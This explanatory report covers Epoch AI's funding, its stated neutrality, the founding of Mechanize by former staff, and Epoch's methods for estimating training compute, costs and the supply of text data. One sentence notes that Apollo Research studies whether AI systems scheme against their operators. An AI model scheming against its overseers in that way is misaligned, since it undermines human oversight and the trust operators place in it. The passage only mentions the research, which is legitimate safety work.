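# Epoch AI's trend research and the founding of Mechanize

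## What Epoch AI is and who pays for it

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that measures how fast artificial intelligence is growing. Most of its money has come from funders who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible.

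The quarrel that followed was mostly within two overlapping groups, the effective altruism movement and the AI safety community. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The safety community consists of the researchers, funders and forum writers whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Some people in these groups thought that money meant to make AI safer had ended up helping people who wanted to speed it up. Others answered that Epoch had never promised to take a side. The dispute therefore depends largely on what Epoch was, who paid for it and what it told its funders.

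### What Epoch measures

A company trains a language model by running text through it and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. The text is split into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Each arithmetic operation in training is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip doing a million billion operations a second would need about 16,000 years to do that many, so developers use many chips at once.

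Epoch keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems, the oldest from 1950, and lists the compute used to train each one where it can find or estimate the figure. It keeps others on chips, data centres and AI companies. It also tests models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models, and writes some benchmarks itself. The best known of these is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for.

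These numbers can help people make AI safer or more capable. A regulator can use them to decide which models need oversight, and a company can use them to decide how large a model to build next. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that many of its projects may help advance the state of the art, though that is not why Epoch takes them on. On Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a fundraising page for Epoch, one donor worried that good public data might persuade more people that AI is a big deal and that they should race to build it. The donor still made a small gift, guessing that most of those people already knew.

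### From volunteers to a nonprofit

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. They thought the field had too much hype and too little measurement. In early 2022 they published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper on the training compute of more than 100 models from across the field's history. *The Economist* and the statistics site Our World in Data featured it, and after that success the group set up an organisation. Epoch has given its founding date as 2021, 2022 and April 2022; the 2021 date presumably includes the group's time as volunteers.

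Seven founders introduced themselves that June in Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*. They were Sevilla (director), Besiroglu (associate director), Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They planned to study trends in machine learning and build quantitative forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Sevilla became the project's public face, and Henshall (2024) profiled him for *TIME* in *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* when he was 28.

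For almost three years Epoch was a project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism, and not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal and tax status to a project and usually handles its money. Early in 2025, shortly before the three researchers left, Epoch became an independent 501(c)(3), the usual form of tax-exempt charity in the US, as Epoch AI (2026) reported in its review of the year.

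Epoch got its own board when it became independent. In January 2026 the members were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Davidson had advised Epoch in 2022 while working at Open Philanthropy, its main funder. Cotra had built a well-known forecasting model that Ho explained in one of Epoch's first publications.

### What Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett did there

Besiroglu was the most senior of the three, a co-founder and the associate director. Before Epoch, he had done research at MIT's FutureTech lab and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had led strategy at the forecasting site Metaculus. He studied the economics of computing. When Epoch advertised for a hardware researcher in mid-2023, the job involved working closely with him on "models of the future of AI". In a later advertisement, from 2024 or before, Epoch sought an economist to report to him and help build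 what it called an integrated assessment model for AI automation. Such a model ties AI development to the whole economy, much as climate economists tie emissions to output. Epoch released one in 2025, called GATE, in which investment in chips and research automates more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment.

Erdil was a researcher. He and Besiroglu wrote *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* (2022), on how much less compute a given result needed because of better methods. They then reviewed the arguments that AI could cause explosive economic growth. According to the summary of this review in Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, leading theories of growth imply that AI that could replace workers in most tasks might make frontier economies grow ten times faster. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were the large unknowns.

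Barnett, also a researcher, worked on forecasting. He co-wrote "The Direct Approach" (2023), which proposes a way to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that can reliably do tasks of a given length. That year Epoch estimated that training AI able to do most economically useful tasks would take between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, after allowing for better algorithms. Epoch called the method speculative.

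So all three were studying the automation of work before they founded a company to pursue it. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher grade. Epoch's closest work to this was a set of pilot benchmarks on software engineering and remote work. It is unclear how many people left Epoch to start Mechanize. The launch announcement named three founders, but Sevilla wrote two months later that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had gone to create the company.

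### Grants and donations

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been Epoch's main funder from the start. It is a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, put its giving at more than $750 million a year, so Epoch was never one of its big commitments, though its grants made up nearly all of Epoch's funding. The amounts below come from Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists donations of $70,000 or more.

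| Date | Amount from Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" on AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
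| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These come to about $47.8 million, or about 96 percent of the money from listed donations with stated amounts. Only about $13.3 million of that came before April 2025. Whatever the funder thought of Mechanize, it kept funding Epoch. Its October 2026 grant alone is more than four times what Epoch spent in all of 2025.

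Epoch dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, a record kept by the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates it to February 2025. Epoch's date fits its accounts better, because adding the grant to its listed donations for 2025 would bring them to about $14 million, and it reported raising only $10.3 million that year.

Open Philanthropy's April 2023 grant to Epoch matters most to the later dispute. On 2 February 2023, Epoch appealed for funding on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. It then had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts, and $1.96 million in funding from Open Philanthropy. It asked for $6.07 million, with $2.64 million for the year from October 2023 and $3.42 million for the year ending in September 2025. Two months later, Open Philanthropy granted about $850,000 more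 than the full amount requested, and Epoch reported at the end of 2023 that it had raised enough to cover its expenses through September 2025.

The three researchers left five months before that period ended, so some critics asked whether the donors had got what they thought they were paying for. No one can tell which donor's money paid which salary in those months. According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, the institute raised another $7 million in 2024 and spent $3 million.

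Several of the smaller donors also have ties to the safety community. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk, gave $600,000 in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run future, gave $100,000 in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 for a pilot benchmark, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid $165,000 over two years for tracking AI models in biology. Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000 for general support, and Girish Sastry gave $100,000 for research on robotics.

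### Commissioned work

Epoch also sells research. Its clients have included four leading AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic), the British government's technology department, the EU AI Office and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital commissioned research on trends in reinforcement learning in 2025, and the hedge fund Bridgewater has paid for consultations. Epoch says that it charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its clients, and that it seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes. It holds some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects them to do well in the scenarios where its work matters most.

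Epoch names its clients but doesn't publish how much they pay, so the total is hard to tell. The $10.3 million for 2025 covers both donors and clients, and the listed donations for that year come to almost $10 million, which leaves little for clients. The same subtraction for 2024, the year of the first FrontierMath contract, leaves close to $3 million. Both figures are rough, since small gifts and the timing of payments could change them a good deal.

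Epoch had 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025. It spent $5 million that year and carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations.

### How Epoch described its purpose

Epoch did not call itself an AI safety organisation in any of the announcements, appeals and job advertisements that follow, though some of the early ones come fairly close. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, Epoch's *Trends in Machine Learning* opened with the hope that understanding the field would lead to "better AI governance and prioritization of AI risk". The June 2022 announcement was drier, saying that Epoch would "support AI strategy" by informing grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. But a footnote pointed to an argument that the speed of AI progress matters a great deal for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.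 Possible harm also came up at once, when one commenter on the EA Forum version argued for more openness in such research while granting that people who do it must stay mindful of how it could cause harm.

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the first grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and the later general grants of 2023 and 2024 went under the same heading. Open Philanthropy described the purpose more narrowly, writing in April 2023 that Epoch studies trends "to better understand the pace of progress" and to help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects.

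Epoch's appeal of February 2023 had a similar mixture. Epoch said it wanted to "enable better governance during this economic transition" and to study "which levers can be used to influence AI progress". By the middle of that year the wording was more neutral. An advertisement for a hardware researcher described Epoch as an independent organisation working on machine learning trends "and the economic consequences of AI". In its 2024 advertisement for an economist, Epoch promised to help "policymakers and the public think more clearly". Some talk of harm remained. Wellfound's *Epoch careers*, an undated recruiting profile, describes Epoch as helping society to benefit from AI "while avoiding potential harms", and early in 2025 Epoch AI's *Our Funding* still mentioned the "responsible development of AI".

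Epoch's recruiting stayed close to effective altruism. In late 2022 it offered a data analyst the chance to prepare for "roles in the effective altruism community". Two years later merilalama (2024), in *Epoch AI is hiring for multiple roles*, asked EA Forum readers to pass on job openings because several of Epoch's best hires had come through "EA networks". *Epoch AI*, a listing by 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people in the movement, linked to the group's guide on preventing an AI-related catastrophe. Someone who found Epoch through these channels could easily have taken it for a safety group, even if Epoch never called itself one.

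Sevilla stated the institute's position most directly in June 2025, two months after the departures. He wrote that staff were split on whether advancing AI would be good for the world, and that Epoch as an organisation was "decidedly neutral" on the question. It would take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, provided their main purpose was public understanding. He gave the examples of two former colleagues. Hobbhahn had left to found Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them, and Besiroglu had left to found Mechanize.

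## How Epoch estimates training compute

Epoch's best-known finding is that the training compute of the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. Many developers don't publish the compute behind their models, so Epoch often estimates it from other facts, such as a model's size or the number of chips its developer used. Epoch counts only the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes earlier experiments.

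### Choosing the models

At a recent count, Epoch's database held 3,731 models, 1,429 of them (38 percent) with a compute figure, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. A model is eligible if it was actually trained and is reliably documented. Staff have marked 1,128 models as notable, and Epoch uses these to study trends.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or comparable importance in the history of the field. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1 percent of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so the threshold is now at least about $5 million. Staff can add other models at their discretion.

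These rules have changed. In 2022 and 2024 a model needed only 1,000 citations, and there was no cost test. A cost test favours large models by design, so growth rates published in different years for "notable models" cover slightly different groups. The current headline figure mostly avoids this problem, because it uses only language models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they came out. But that ranking depends on Epoch's compute estimates, so a model is more likely to make the list if Epoch has overestimated its compute.

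Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated web search, and staff add others by hand. Prominent models usually appear within days, but obscure ones can take months. If a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most compute. Coverage is good for language and vision models since 2018 but thin for the years before 2010, which have only 215 entries.

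### Estimating from the architecture

Sometimes a developer simply publishes the number. Inflection AI, for example, announced that Inflection-2 took 10^25 FLOP. When there is no such announcement, Epoch has two main methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes in detail. It prefers to count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the forward pass, a typical language model makes its prediction using about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass computes how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

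GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Some newer models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. Epoch counts only the active parameters in these models. An outsider therefore needs to know the active share as well as the total size, and developers may publish neither.

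### Estimating from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so in practice they reach only a fraction of that peak, called utilisation. For large training runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent. Only 63 of Epoch's 3,731 entries record utilisation, so Epoch has to guess it in most cases, which is why it prefers to count operations. In its 2022 work the team often assumed 10 percent, and assuming 30 percent for the same run would triple the estimate.

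Meta published enough about its 2023 model Llama 2-70B to try both methods. Training took about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each with a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two answers are 9 percent apart, so the formulas work well when the inputs are good.

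GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a harder case. OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training data. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s for between 90 and 165 days, with a 10 percent chance of being below each range and a 10 percent chance of being above it. Epoch used these ranges to estimate the cost of the run, but they also give a rough figure for compute. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

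| | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs low | 40,000 | 90 | 30% | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Middle values | 63,000 | 122 | 40% | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| All inputs high | 100,000 | 165 | 50% | 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest estimate is almost eight times the lowest. The three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, provided Epoch has the right data centre and roughly the right dates.

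Even the compute estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run, is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's statements about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. To reach Epoch's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have to run at about 57 percent of their 16-bit peak, slightly above the typical range. Rounding could explain this, or xAI could have used a less precise number format for some of the work, which lets the chips run faster. Epoch counts an operation the same way whatever its precision. Both figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch warns are often vague.

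### When there is almost nothing to go on

Epoch sometimes infers a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would usually produce the model's score. It combines the estimates from many benchmarks with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

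This assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the others did. Epoch tries to allow for this by comparing leading 2024 models only with models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But if a developer has found better methods and kept them secret, the estimate for its model will be too high. Epoch also tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the argument would be circular.

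### Confidence levels

Epoch gives each entry a label that stands for a 90 percent confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and the amount of training data), which is usually compute.

Epoch still labels an estimate Confident if utilisation is the only thing it had to guess. It labels an estimate Likely when there is a gap like the one for MedBERT, a medical model. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one chip but didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

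Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Taken literally, Epoch's uncertainty label for it allows anything from about 7 × 10^23, roughly twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10^26, more than Grok 4's. The actual uncertainty is presumably much smaller, but Epoch's three labels are too broad to reflect that.

### Fitting the line

Epoch then plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fits a straight line, since growth by a constant factor each year is linear on a logarithmic scale. If the slope is *b* powers of ten per year, compute grows by a factor of 10^*b* each year. A slope of 0.7 means compute grows about fivefold a year, or doubles every 5.2 months.

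To test how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample, Epoch draws new random samples from the same data, fits a line to each and reports the spread. It did this 1,000 times in its 2024 study. Random errors in the estimates for individual models mostly cancel out, but errors shared by many models don't. If Epoch overestimated the training compute of most of the recent models from secretive developers, nearly every sample would contain some of them, so nearly every line would be too steep and the published intervals wouldn't reveal the error.

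The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI found that training compute for all notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. For models among the ten largest at their release, compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period but 4.2 after about 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3 times a year, because they raise the trend line just before the slowdown.

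Training compute for notable language models grew much faster, at 9.5 times a year from mid-2017. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and having to catch up with the largest systems of other kinds. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about five times a year after mid-2020. Epoch summarised all these results as "4–5x" a year, which seems fair, though it involved some judgement.

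### From 3.4 months to 5.2

The first widely known estimate of growth in training compute came from OpenAI in 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) noted that their estimate used only about 15 data points.

Epoch collected more than 120 models and found that training compute doubled about every six months. It argued that many forecasts based on OpenAI's work had assumed growth that was too fast by roughly a factor of two. The "three eras" of the title were more speculative. Before about 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. The doubling time fell to about six months with the arrival of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many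 layers. In 2015 or 2016, big companies began producing a separate group of very large models. Their compute started at 100 to 1,000 times that of other systems of the time and doubled about every ten months. Epoch no longer uses that third trend in its headline figure.

| Study | What it covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | About 15 models, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | About 11.5 times |
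| Epoch, 2022 | More than 120 models; the rate is for the deep learning era | About 6 months | About 4 times |
| Epoch, 2024 | Notable and frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.2 to 6 months | 4 to 5 times |
| Epoch, November 2026 | Largest language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

The latest row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and Epoch gives it a 90 percent interval of four to six times a year. Differences within that range compound. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of 1,024 at four times a year, 3,125 at five, and 7,776 at six. A forecast for 2031 is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than seven, even if the trend holds.

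Epoch checked its 2024 figure by projecting forward from GPT-3. If compute had grown four times a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. At five times a year, it would have used 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was between the two. This is mild support at best, since GPT-4 was already in the data and its compute was a rough guess. Epoch acknowledged that someone with data only up to 2020 would have projected growth of anywhere from three to seven times a year.

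The increase in the number of chips accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute since 2018. In Epoch AI's breakdown, each year developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and got chips 1.4 times as fast.

### What the training runs cost

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. To estimate each model's cost, they spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, counted the share used in training, and added the cost of energy. If that trend continued, the largest models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

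Epoch now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, while compute grows 5 times a year. The difference is roughly explained by the computing power that a dollar buys, which has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. For Grok 4, Epoch calculated its $490 million estimate in two ways, by pricing the chip-hours at rental rates of about $2 and by adding up depreciation and electricity. Both calculations use the same figure of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't make that figure more certain.

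### Whether the growth can last until 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch examined four possible limits on the growth of training compute: power, chips, training data and delays in the computer network. They found that power and chips were the tightest, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4.

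Epoch estimated that a single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A network of sites across the United States might have 2 to 45 gigawatts and reach 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch expected chip manufacturers to be able to supply the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s for training, enough for 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. These estimates cover what would be physically possible and leave open whether any company would pay for it.

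The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If the company used all of it for one nine-month training run at 40 percent utilisation, the hardware formula gives a total of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP under the same assumptions. That is far more than any known run but only a sixth of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would require much larger sites or several sites working together.

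Chip supply may become a problem sooner. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the largest training runs. Leading developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI expects the room for this to shrink within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production, and the industry already spends almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

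Developers also can't keep lengthening training runs for much longer. A developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built on old chips and old methods, and would have done better to start later. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, and expects the largest models to reach it around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

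### Reinforcement learning and the rest of the compute

The architecture formula suits pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It works less well for reinforcement learning, which now takes much more compute than it used to. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from some of them. To estimate the total, an outsider would have to know how many attempts there were, how long they ran and how many the developer used for training, but developers seldom publish any of this.

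RL also complicates hardware estimates, because chips are less busy during RL than during pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for RL in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the same chips.

RL has also changed how developers use their compute. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then developers found that RL could teach models to reason through problems at length. Epoch roughly estimates that this let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI put ten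 times as much compute into RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

Epoch expected this to be temporary. RL compute was growing about tenfold every four months from a small base, and once it made up a large part of the total, developers would have to enlarge the whole training run to keep increasing it. But Epoch noted in a footnote that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Growth of five times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The headline trend follows the largest models, which often weren't the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, was larger than its rivals but didn't clearly beat them.

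It is also unclear what should count as training. A company can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch has asked whether the smaller model's total should include the compute for the larger. The same question applies to experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures were 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had published their accounts to sell stock. The shares of actual FLOP could differ from these shares of spending, because chips tend to stand idle more during experiments.

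Training compute also leaves out inference, the running of a finished model. This matters more now that models reason at length before they answer and work as agents on long tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two models with the same training compute can perform very differently if one uses more compute for each answer.

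### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reported that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, had revealed the same thing that day. McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN 2026). The overestimates therefore can't be explained by Anthropic counting only pretraining.

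Some outside estimates were clearly too high. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, lowered that estimate by about a factor of four. The earlier figure was based partly on what Anthropic charged for the models and on guesses about its profit margin and chip utilisation. Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and suspected that the largest Claude models had used more than 10^26 FLOP.

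It is less clear how far the criticism applies to Epoch. At least one of its Claude estimates was already modest. In September 2025 it listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models with less than three times GPT-4's compute, or below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But Kaplan's figure is for 2026 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older. The criticism may apply more to Epoch's forecasts. Epoch projected that developers would have released about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That now looks high if other leading developers resemble Anthropic, but they may not, and xAI seems to have trained much larger models. Epoch doesn't seem to have replied by the day after Kaplan's post.

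The disclosure also doesn't mean that Anthropic needs little compute. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours and costs about $140 million. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went on serving customers and on experiments, which estimates of training compute don't include.

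## How Epoch estimates the supply of training data

Language models learn from text, and the largest training sets have grown much faster than people write. If that continues, developers will eventually have used all the public text worth training on. Epoch has forecast the date twice. In 2022, six of its seven founders expected high-quality text to run out before 2026 (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*). In a 2024 revision of the paper (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues), the same six people put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and wrote that, if trends continued, developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (80 percent interval).

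### Counting the text

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so the researchers used Google's search results to estimate the size of its index. They chose 100 words, some common and some rare, measured how often each one appeared in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

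At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is spam, duplicates or badly written text. The researchers estimated that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of it without making their models noticeably worse.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. The first few passes work almost as well as new text, but the gains shrink after about four, according to the research reviewed in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Epoch therefore counted repetition as multiplying the stock by two to five. Values near the middle of these ranges roughly reproduce its result:

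510 trillion × 20% × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

Epoch's 90 percent interval for the usable stock of training data is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. About 100 trillion tokens of the central estimate would be distinct text, and the rest would be repeats of that text.

Google's index hasn't grown steadily over the past decade, even though the number of internet users has. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, or that Google may limit the index to save money. If Google does, there is more public text than estimated, though Google would presumably drop the least useful pages first.

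### How fast training sets grow

Epoch combined two projections of demand. The first extended the historical trend, in which training sets grew 2.4 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.0. The second started from training compute and used a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by using about 20 tokens per parameter. The architecture formula for training compute then becomes:

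training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The best size for a training set grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows four to five times a year, training sets should grow 2.0 to 2.2 times a year, slightly slower than the historical trend. By this rule, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch calculated 5 × 10^28 FLOP and expected developers to reach that level in 2028.

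Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. It produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about ten times the 20-token ratio. Epoch built a simple model of a developer's revenue and costs and found that overtraining by as much as 100 times could sometimes be most profitable.

For the same compute, overtraining by a factor of *k* uses √*k* times as much data. Overtraining fivefold therefore brings the date forward by about a year, and overtraining a hundredfold by almost three years. These shifts fit Epoch's published dates of 2028 with no overtraining, 2027 with fivefold overtraining and 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

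### Working out the date

The basic calculation needs only three numbers:

years left = ln(stock ÷ current dataset) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Llama 3 came out in April 2024 with 15 trillion tokens. With a stock of 300 trillion and growth of 2.5 times a year:

ln(300 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.5) = 3.00 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 3.3 years

That gives the second half of 2027. Epoch's central date is slightly later, partly because its compute projection grows more slowly. The formula treats the stock as fixed. If the stock grew 7 percent a year, as Epoch assumed in 2022 for ordinary web text, the date would be only about three months later.

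The growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI has since estimated 3.7 times a year for language models, but its data go back to 2010 and include many early models trained on fewer than a million words. The largest models are a better guide. GPT-3's training set held about 370 billion words in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. That is about 2.5 times a year, or 2.4 after converting GPT-3's words into tokens, so 2.5 seems reasonable for that period.

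The table gives the years left from April 2024 and the year in which the text would run out:

| Growth per year | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 (2027) | 4.3 (2028) | 6.1 (2030) |
| 2.5 times | 2.1 (2026) | 3.3 (2027) | 4.6 (2028) |
| 3.7 times | 1.5 (2025) | 2.3 (2026) | 3.2 (2027) |

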